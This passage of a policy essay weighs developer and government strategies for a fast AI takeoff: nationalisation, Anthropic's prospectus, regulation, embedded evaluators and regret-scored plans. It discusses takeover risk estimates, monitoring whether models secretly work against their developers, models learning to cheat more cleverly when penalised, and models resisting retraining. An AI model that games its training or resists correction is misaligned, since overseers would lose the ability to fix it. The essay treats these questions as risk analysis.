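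The model also assumes that intervention does not change the chance of disaster. Officials could make a takeoff safer by stopping a reckless company, or more dangerous by driving away the staff who check its models. Rushing might even make intervention more likely, because a company that cuts corners is more likely to have an accident that alarms officials. If p₂ were higher than p₁, rushing would never be the better choice in this model.

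Finally, a company's founders, investors and staff would lose different things in a takeover, and any of them could resist a decision to rush.

### Talk of nationalisation

AI executives were openly discussing nationalisation by early 2026. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman said it had long seemed to him that it might be better if AGI "were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory, according to the news site Futurism. Taken at face value, the remark means Altman puts S fairly close to V, at least for a well-run project. But he risked little by saying so, because he did not expect it to happen.

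OpenAI's conduct suggests that it preferred a deal well short of a government takeover. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI signed an agreement that allowed broad lawful use. OpenAI says the agreement also bans mass domestic surveillance, fully autonomous weapons and automated high-stakes decisions, according to Vesti.bg's *Президентът на Anthropic атакува OpenAI заради сделка с Пентагона*. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, asked whether this position was principled or opportunistic. Hard Fork podcast co-host Casey Newton thought OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, did not want nationalisation for now and that a deal might ease pressure on the whole industry, Futurism reports.

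If OpenAI's description is accurate, it got limits close to the two that led to Anthropic losing its military business. Other developers could conclude that the government cares less about the limits themselves than about who sets them and whether the company is on good terms with officials, which would give them a reason to seek favour. Altman's later idea of giving the government 5% of each AI company fits this strategy, since 5% is a small share to give up in return for keeping control, although he may also want the public to share in the profits.

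Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said that AI companies invite the nationalisation of their technology when they boast that they will take everyone's white-collar jobs and then turn away the military. Palantir makes its money from the military, so Karp had an interest in that conclusion. Elon Musk called his argument a good point.

In May 2025, David Sacks said that Anthropic's warnings presented legitimate worries in their most sensational form to serve an agenda, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In September 2026, Freedom Bunker reports, he argued that if Dario Amodei truly believed that frontier AI could end humanity, he had no business running Anthropic. That argument could easily lead to the question of who should run the company instead.

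The events of 2026 only partly support the idea that warnings lead to state control. Anthropic gave more warnings than its competitors and faced more government action. But the Pentagon acted after Anthropic refused contract terms, and the Commerce Department acted after a jailbreak. The warnings may have made both actions easier to justify. If developers come to believe that warnings lead to seizure, they will have a reason to stop giving them. Officials would then lose one of their few early signs of a takeoff.

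### Early access and rented computers

The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access to advanced models and constant consultation about major launches. In the model, a developer that shares early hopes to lower p₁ by sparing officials a surprise. There is little evidence so far that this works. Anthropic told the government about Fable 5 several times before releasing it, but the government still forced it offline three days later.

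Hiding progress is also hard for a company that rents its computers. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, regardless of how much it uses. It has also agreed to pay Musk's SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Google and SpaceXAI build competing models. Any of these suppliers might notice a sudden jump in Anthropic's chip use, even without knowing what the chips were doing, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic did not stop it from talking to the government in June. The Cairo Review expects cloud providers to become something like regulators, sharing control over releases with developers and the state.

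Relying on outside suppliers therefore raises p₂ towards p₁ and weakens the case for rushing. Google runs its own data centres, so it has no outside data-centre operator that could report it.

The same contracts lower S. Anthropic expects to owe SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, so it could still owe about $37 billion over a year in which an order stopped it from selling its models. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could survive a temporary ban. A long ban would be much more dangerous because, as Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, failing to meet some obligations could put it in default on others. A developer in that position has more to lose from an order to stop, and so more reason to finish before one arrives.

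Moving abroad would not help a developer much, because the best chips and the largest cloud companies are American or depend on American permission, and model weights are the clearest case of an export that the Commerce Department could block. Foreign customers can leave far more easily than developers can. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks nobody abroad would trust an American AI company partly owned by its government, according to *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). If Marcus is right, a developer would lose foreign sales even if the government took only a small stake.

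### What Anthropic told its investors

A company selling shares to the American public has to publish a prospectus, known as an S-1, that lists the main risks to its business. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and included several forms of government action among the risks.

Anthropic told investors that the federal ban and the supply-chain designation could cost it revenue, and that measures like the June export controls could recur, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. It also disclosed the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the White House's review of models before release,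 and possible antitrust action over the company's deals with its suppliers. Anthropic warned that its public positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas, but it did not promise to change those positions.

One of these risks depends on Anthropic's competitors. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic wrote that a serious accident involving any frontier AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses". In the model's terms, a careless developer's accident raises a careful developer's p₁.

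Reports differ on whether Anthropic mentioned outright seizure. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) listed "possible nationalization" among the political risks. Two weeks later, *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) argued that the prospectus might be missing the danger that the government could take control for far less than the $1.4 trillion at which the company hoped to list. Both could be right if Anthropic warned of a takeover without warning that the government might pay so little.

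Anthropic's share structure suggests one way that a cheap takeover might happen. Zvi explains that the founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A government that took only that share could outvote everyone else without buying their stock, although a separate trust would still elect most of the board. Courts would have to decide what that share was worth. Public shareholders might lose little at first, while the founders would lose most of their control. The founders also decide how fast the company moves, so their S matters most to whether it rushes.

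A list of risks in a prospectus is modest evidence of what managers expect, because lawyers tend to include anything that might later prompt a lawsuit. Comparing Anthropic's warnings with SpaceX's is more informative. SpaceX warned that it could lose government business if its relations with government agencies worsened, a normal worry for a contractor. Anthropic gets less than 1% of its revenue from government contracts, but warned that official hostility could also drive away private customers and partners. Its revenue over the previous year was about $35 billion, so those contracts were worth less than $350 million. Yet the company says that its exclusion from military work has cost it billions, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. If so, most of the loss must be business it expected to win or sales to customers outside government.

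Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* suggests that the company may have timed its share sale to come before a more hostile Congress arrived in January. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic had enormous computing bills and investors were eager to buy. But a listing does offer some protection. It gives a court a market price for setting compensation, and it gives many voters a reason to object to a cheap seizure.

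It also gives the company a new reason to hurry. Zvi interprets the prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Mills reports that Anthropic also told investors its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

### Who asks for rules, and why

Anthropic had been asking for rules well before the government acted against it. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in spring 2025 the company lobbied Congress against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, while most technology executives were trying to win over the new administration. White House staff came to see the company as an obstacle. That autumn it was the only major AI company to support California's SB 53 publicly. According to The Decoder's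 *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, OpenAI said after the law passed that it could "live with it".

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's reasoning fits the model closely. He wanted simple rules early to avoid the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that he thought had held back nuclear power. In other words, the company would accept a small, predictable burden now to avoid a heavy, unpredictable one later.

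Sacks called this "regulatory capture", meaning a company shaping the rules to suit itself. In August 2026 he predicted that a proposed testing body, which he said Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were behind, would become a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. The companies opposing rules have interests too. Buntz reports that President Trump called off the May signing of his executive order after Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg phoned him to object to its 90-day review period. A few weeks later, according to Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt, some of the investors who had warned that the Biden administration would shut down powerful models cheered when Trump's officials did so.

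A request for regulation can be both sincere and self-interested. A company that believes accidents are likely, and that any accident will bring harsh rules for everyone, has a selfish reason to want its competitors to be careful. The worrying requests are those that would help the company without making anyone safer.

A developer's call for regulation is less likely to be self-serving if the rule would hurt the developer. Amodei says that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so his proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days could use up much of a leader's advantage. Critics replied that Anthropic wanted the delay because it had fallen behind. They had some grounds in September, when Amodei first called for a slowdown, because Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI that summer. But by late October Zvi thought that Anthropic clearly had the best model on sale,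 and a month later Amodei asked for more regulation. A company that only wanted to catch up would probably have lost interest in regulation by then. METR found that Anthropic had much better models in its laboratory that summer than it was selling, which also weakens the critics' case.

What a company does before the law requires it is weaker evidence of its sincerity than it seems. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is far shorter than the one it wants Congress to impose, and Zvi reads the prospectus as saying that most of its proposals make sense only if the whole industry adopts them. That could be an excuse, but a sincere company would say the same if it thought that slowing down alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic told investors that stricter Western rules could help competitors in less regulated countries, so it was at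 least asking for rules it expected to put it at a disadvantage.

Private lobbying is better evidence than public statements, because the public isn't the audience. Anthropic angered the White House in 2025 by defending the states' power to regulate, but in October 2026 it supported the industry's draft of a federal bill, which would have limited that power. Comparing the company's suggested wording for bills with Amodei's essays would show how far they differ. The antitrust suits over alleged coordination between developers might also bring internal emails into court.

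A change of position can also be revealing if new evidence doesn't explain it. Musk opposed a 90-day review in May and called for a slowdown in September. He might have wanted to hold back competitors that were ahead of xAI, but OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face between those dates, which could also explain the change. Anthropic will face a harder test if it finishes a model far ahead of everyone else's while Congress is still debating the waiting period, because it could then gain a great deal by quietly dropping its support.

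## Which strategies hold up

A developer has to choose its takeoff strategy before it knows what governments will do. A robust strategy does acceptably well whether the state stays out, intervenes or comes into conflict with a rival. Several well-known plans are not robust because they work only if the company keeps control of its models and stays ahead of everyone else.

### Four futures

In a future where governments are little involved, they buy models and ask for voluntary tests, but companies still decide what to train and when to stop. In the other three futures, governments restrict AI development, take it over as a national project, or face a rival state that interferes through theft, sabotage or threats of war.

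These are close to the four scenarios of Barnett and Scher, except that their version of restriction is a worldwide halt, while a real restriction might apply to only one company. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as no lower in a light-touch world than under a national project. They rate it as moderate where states hold each other back with threats of sabotage, but they think war is much more likely there than in a light-touch world.

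One future can quickly turn into another. In June 2026 Anthropic went from little government involvement to restriction in a day, and the restriction ended 18 days later. A successful theft by a rival state could lead to a takeover at home. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that planners should therefore cover all the main possibilities before working out any one in detail. Suppose a plan works only in a future with a 25% chance of happening, and also needs three other things to go right, each with an 80% chance. It will succeed about 13% of the time. More work on its details could never raise the chance of success above 25%, but adding a rough plan for a second future might.

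### Plans for different levels of political will

In a related approach, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sorts plans by how much political will they need, and so by how much time they give people for safety work (*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, 2025).

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with a slow, controlled takeoff |
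| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, by using up its lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Nobody; a small team inside a company does what it can | Whatever the team manages with limited compute |
| E | Nobody | Almost none |

Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI takeover rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. He concludes that people should mostly work on Plans C and D, which depend on companies' staff and leaders.

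The scale works well as long as governments use their power to gain time. But a government can take a strong interest in AI and want to speed it up. If officials merged the laboratories to beat China, a company that had been following Plan C would end up in Plan D or E, even though the state was more involved than ever. The safety team would then have little compute and little authority, and its managers would be in a hurry. Plan D is about getting useful work done in those conditions, so practice at it would help in a national project as well as in a careless company.

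### Plans that rest on a private lead

Four common plans assume that the developer's position relative to its competitors will decide how the takeoff goes. Each has weaknesses in all four futures.

| Plan | Little involvement | Restriction | Takeover | Rival interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race ahead, then spend the lead on safety | Works only if the leader really does stop | The order may use up the lead | New managers need not keep the promise | A stolen model wipes out most of the lead |
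| Work in secret | Nobody outside catches mistakes | Officials who find out late react more harshly | The state inherits a laboratory it doesn't understand | Foreign spies may know more than the developer's own government |
| Slow down alone | Competitors catch up or overtake | Officials may restrict a careful company because of someone else's accident | The company has less to bargain with | The rival's own laboratories keep going |
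| Join a rival near the finish | Nobody agrees on who is close enough or careful enough | An order against the leader stops both | The merger does part of the government's work for it | One target replaces two |

Of the four strategies, racing ahead has the strongest case if there is little government involvement. The company builds a model good enough to help with safety research, then uses its lead to make sure it can control that model before building more powerful ones. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the plan assumes that a responsible company is ahead and that its leaders will accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. Amodei also thinks the leading company is best placed to interest its competitors in safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them,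 and finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. But he admits that being in front also speeds up the whole field.

Zvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that critics of Anthropic point to its comment, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this can slow down only as far as its lead allows. Suppose it has a four-month lead and plans to spend three months studying its existing model. If the government stops all its work, including safety research, for two months while competitors carry on, it will have only two months of lead left for the three-month study. An order that stops training but lets staff study the model would do much less harm, because the planned work could continue. The developer can't control which order it gets, which makes it difficult to know when to slow down.

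A developer working in secret would avoid both orders only until the secret got out, which would probably not take long. Some of the employees who signed July's open letter, which Zvi reprinted, would probably tell officials about a hidden takeoff. The developer would also have to hide the takeoff from foreign intelligence services, which are better at finding such things than the Commerce Department is. If Beijing learned first, the developer would face a hostile state without help from its own government, which would not know that help was needed.

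### Anthropic's six weeks

The best evidence on slowing down unilaterally comes from Anthropic. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. The delay is in addition to the 14-day waiting period Anthropic is trying out.

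The six-week delay will do very little to slow a takeoff. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. Continued research makes up for more than 90% of the six weeks, because researchers can still run experiments, improve their methods and use existing models, and the training run benefits from what they learn. The 14-day rule would do more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff, the same model estimates that it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

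Outsiders also can't check either promise. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that five weeks before Amodei's essay, the company's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Anthropic's newest products came out on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Anthropic probably gave up more by holding back Mythos from February to June, since Amodei says this used up a significant part of a lead of several months.

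Even so, the six-week delay may be worthwhile because it would give Anthropic time to work on security. Theft of the weights is a danger in every future, and stronger protection would still be useful if the government took over the company. The delay would set the frontier back by an estimated couple of days, which is too little to slow AI down much but also means that Anthropic could prepare without giving up much progress.

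A real slowdown would require a much greater sacrifice, and competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, as the open letter described. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics whose list Zvi discusses, notes that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped earlier commitments to slow or stop unilaterally when the company could not show that the risks were under control.

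Some people want careful companies to stop anyway. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this strategy SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and opposes it. Zvi summarises his argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. According to this summary, a global pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen. The fallback is for careful people inside the leading companies to do as well as they can, and it gets worse if they all resign to support the pause. Zvi replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that resigning loudly does work.

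Which of them is right depends partly on what the government does next. If it stays out, the people who resign lose their influence over the most dangerous work, and Alexander's objection is strong. If their resignations help bring about rules for every company, the careful company loses much less, because its competitors have to stop too. But if officials respond with a national project, they will recruit from those who stayed, who may be the people least worried about safety.

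The AI Futures Project wants governments to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to reach an agreement with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland, a member of the project, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. He thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary, far longer than the American lead over China. The plan has the merit of saying what to do if China won't agree, but no company could carry it out.

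### Joining a rival near the finish

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing and start helping if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* considers a similar choice for Magma, an imaginary leading developer. Magma's plan could end in three ways: AI makes its human researchers obsolete, frontier developers agree on a pause of perhaps four months or longer, or Magma lets itself be overtaken, an outcome labelled "self-destruction".

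Joining a rival, like merging into a national project, could let the leader pause for longer, because its nearest competitor would now be helping.

The promise is hard to trigger, however. By late 2026 more than one company could argue that it had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and each would say it was the careful one. OpenAI and Anthropic would each have to accept the other's claim to be careful. Shareholders in the company that gave up would object, and competition law gives the government a say even if no official is thinking about a takeoff. Companies planning a large merger in the United States generally have to notify the government and wait 30 days, so a deal announced at the start of a two-week takeoff could not close before the takeoff ended unless officials shortened the wait.

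OpenAI's charter also assumed that the winning project would stay independent. If the government took over the merged company, it would get both teams, both sets of chips and both companies' methods at once. OpenAI would have helped create a national project without any say in how officials ran it. A better version of its promise to help another project would set conditions that apply whoever owns the project, such as outside evaluators on site and a board with the power to stop training. Staff would then know what to ask for if officials, rather than a competitor, invited them to join.

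### Work that a new owner could use

A developer can also prepare in ways that stay useful whoever ends up in charge. The most obvious is to secure the model weights, which slows down thieves in all four futures. A government that took over the company could keep using the same locks, staff rules and isolated computers. But Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that without government help it may be impossible to prevent theft by determined states. A company that wants real protection therefore has to let officials in early, which makes a later takeover easier. Security also doesn't stop an owner from misusing the model, since the owner already has access to it.

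Alignment methods transfer less easily, because a method that makes one model behave may fail on the next. In a lecture series, Christiano introduces the evidence and warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A successor organisation would need a record of the methods that failed as much as the ones that worked, or its staff might spend weeks of a six-month takeoff repeating the failures.

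The evidence that a model is safe also has to be transferable, and much of it currently isn't. Anthropic publishes risk reports, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's own research tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used its models. A government team that inherited only the published report would have the conclusions without much of the data behind them. Companies also test at different intervals. In 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's safety framework called for tests with every doubling of effective compute (a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips), Anthropic's with every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's with every sixfold increase. Over a 24-fold increase, OpenAI would test four times,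 Anthropic twice and Google DeepMind once. A project that merged the three companies would therefore inherit large gaps in the test records of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

A developer could fix much of this in advance by keeping a handover file with its tests in a form that others can run, the raw results, the methods that failed, and a list of safety research to assign to AI systems as soon as they can do it well enough. Barnett and Scher list that last item among the open questions for a national project, and officials in a hurry will probably use whatever plan already exists. But the file would go out of date with each new model and would be valuable to spies, so the company would have to keep updating and guarding it during its busiest months.

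### Evaluators inside the companies

In a government takeover, a handover file is useful only if people can explain it, and some of those people could be outsiders. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

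OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations that it calls embedded assessors.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Narrow redactions; no access to model designs |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
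| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of the company's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models used only internally |
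| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but notes that none of the four evaluators checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. In September, Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of them can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Employees not on an approved list can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo's team until OpenAI knows about it. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet, and that it expects the relationships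 to deepen.

The limits on conversation matter because staff are often the first to notice that something is wrong. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as an essential condition. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired told Zvi's readers that the arrangement would still make it easy to hide things. They have a grievance but also know how the company treats outsiders. One of them watched auditors bargain over small improvements in access after Altman had promised them much more.

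Evaluators would be valuable in all four futures. While governments stay out, evaluators are the closest thing to an inspector. If officials are considering an order, six people who already know the model could tell them within hours what METR's first inquiry took 11 weeks to establish. In June, the White House was relying on what Amazon's chief executive had told it. If two countries agreed to limit AI, experienced evaluators would know what inspectors need to examine.

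Evaluators such as METR have no enforcement power. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Anthropic's comparison of them with bank examiners, who have influence because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a warning, but it can't stop a training run. Its access also depends on an agreement with Anthropic's present management. A government that took over the company could end that agreement on the first day, or classify the work, in which case evaluators without security clearances would have to leave. For the access to survive a takeover, Congress would have to write it into law.

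### Triggers, refusals and verification

If the government restricts a developer, legal triggers agreed in advance would help it most. Suppose a law lets officials stop the internal use of a model for up to 14 days when its test score crosses a published threshold. The order takes effect at once, officials show the company their evidence within two days, and an independent panel must rule on any appeal by the tenth day. A mistaken order would end within ten days, whereas Anthropic waited 18 days in June without a formal decision on whether the government was right. A dangerous model would not run during the appeal because the order would stay in force. Lifland thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models even though its decisions will be disputed. However, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and officials could bypass the procedure with another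 export-control letter unless Congress closed off other routes.

Models that refuse unlawful orders from any owner would matter most after a government takeover, when the company's promises no longer count. A developer might train a model never to help anyone, including its own chief executive or the president, rig an election or spy on judges. That would supplement the safeguards against a coup that Forethought proposes for a national project. But the model can't always tell what is lawful. It might refuse a court-approved wiretap, or carry out an illegal one because somebody showed it a forged warrant.

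A deeper problem is that safety researchers also want people to be able to correct a model that has gone wrong. A model that resists retraining would stop a corrupt owner from removing its refusals, but it would also stop anyone from fixing its mistakes. The least bad answer is probably a model that accepts retraining, together with rules that make it hard for anyone to retrain it in secret. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a member of METR's staff, argues that publishing how companies train their models would make it much harder to hide secret loyalties in systems that governments and armies depend on. Because this would also make companies give up very valuable secrets and erase much of the United States' lead over China, the writer expects something more limited, with outside auditors. Refusals also carry a legal risk, as Anthropic found when the appeals court upheld its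 designation.

Verification tools let one party check what another is doing with its chips. If companies agreed to slow down, each could check the others. A company under a restriction could prove that it was complying and ask officials to lift the order sooner. The board of a national project could check whether its technical staff were keeping to their limits, and rival states could check each other's compliance with a treaty. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests building some of these controls into the chips themselves, but chips already in use would not have them. If owners replaced a quarter of their computing power each year, controls built into every new chip would cover only about 44% of it after two years. Anyone who broke into a control that can limit a chip remotely could also use it against the chip's owner, which is a serious drawback in the future where a rival state interferes.

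### Scoring the strategies

These weaknesses don't rule out preparation, because other strategies have weaknesses too. One way to compare strategies is by regret, the gap between a strategy's score in a given future and the best score any strategy gets in that future. A cautious planner who can't estimate the chances of each future can choose the strategy whose largest regret is smallest.

The scores below are illustrative. They run from 0 for a catastrophe to 10 for a safe takeoff that benefits most people, and rate the outcome for everyone rather than for the company. Racing means getting ahead and then using the lead to work on safety. Slowdown means one company slows down while others don't. Preparation means staying close to the frontier while putting serious time and money into work that a new owner could use. Regret is in brackets.

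| Strategy | Little involvement | Restriction | Takeover | Rival interference | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 7 (0) | 3 (4) | 2 (5) | 1 (4) | 5 |
| Slowdown | 3 (4) | 5 (2) | 4 (3) | 4 (1) | 4 |
| Preparation | 6 (1) | 7 (0) | 7 (0) | 5 (0) | 1 |

Racing scores well when the state stays out, because the company can then carry out its plan. It scores badly in a takeover because the company planned to do most of its safety work last, so officials would receive a very capable model before anyone had finished checking it. Racing does worst against a rival state, which has the most to gain from stealing or destroying a project that is about to win. Slowdown never does very well, since others carry on, but it leaves less for a new owner to misuse and less for a rival to fear. Preparation scores only 5 against a rival because secure weights and good records can't prevent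 a missile strike.

The takeover score for preparation looks the most optimistic, because new management might ignore everything it inherited. But lowering it would hardly change the result. If preparation scored only 2 there, the same as racing, its largest regret would be 2, compared with 4 for both racing and slowdown.

The scores for little government involvement matter much more. If racing scores 10 in that future and preparation scores 4, racing's largest regret is still 5, while preparation's rises to 6 and slowdown's to 7, so racing becomes the best choice. If the other scores stay the same, racing is best whenever it beats preparation by more than five points in that future. The choice between the two therefore depends mostly on how much worse a company would do by preparing if the government leaves it alone.

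A six-point gap is hard to defend. If a success scores 10 and a catastrophe 0, a 10 for racing means no risk, and a 4 for preparation means a 60% chance of catastrophe. Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. A company that spends its lead on safety should do better than that, but a few months would not eliminate the risk. The original score of 7, which implies a 30% risk, is already fairly generous.

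Preparation would deserve a 4 only if it slowed the company so much that a careless competitor overtook it and then probably lost control. The AI Futures Project's estimate of Anthropic's delay suggests that some kinds of preparation would slow a company very little. Others would slow it more. Protection against a determined state, for example, could mean moving researchers into isolated rooms with inferior tools, and nobody has measured how much that would slow a frontier developer. Someone who thinks it would erase the company's lead, and that only one company can be trusted, could reasonably score preparation at 4, but would still have to explain why racing carries no risk.

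Regret also doesn't account for how likely each future is. If the three futures in which a state intervenes are equally likely, racing has the better average under the table's scores only when the chance of little involvement is above 81%. With scores of 10 and 4, that threshold falls to 42%. A developer that accepts the second set of scores and thinks the government will probably stay out should therefore race under either method. After the events of 2026, a company would need strong evidence to put the chance of little involvement above 80%, and Anthropic would need stronger evidence than most companies.

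### What governments can prepare

Governments also don't know whether a fast takeoff is coming. Fist and colleagues therefore recommend only measures that would have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous. They also want to avoid penalising the more careful companies and countries, or creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse. Their suggestions include improving information and expertise, and working on verification technology and diplomacy. They would also extend the American lead over China to gain time for managing the risks. This fits their first criterion less clearly, because a longer lead might make sabotage more likely.

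Officials could start by helping companies that want to protect their model weights and by writing a procedure for emergency orders that includes an appeal. They could also begin vetting outside evaluators for security clearances. The Pentagon took 18 months to clear Anthropic for Top Secret work, so an evaluator who applied on the first day of a six-month takeoff would probably still be waiting when it ended.
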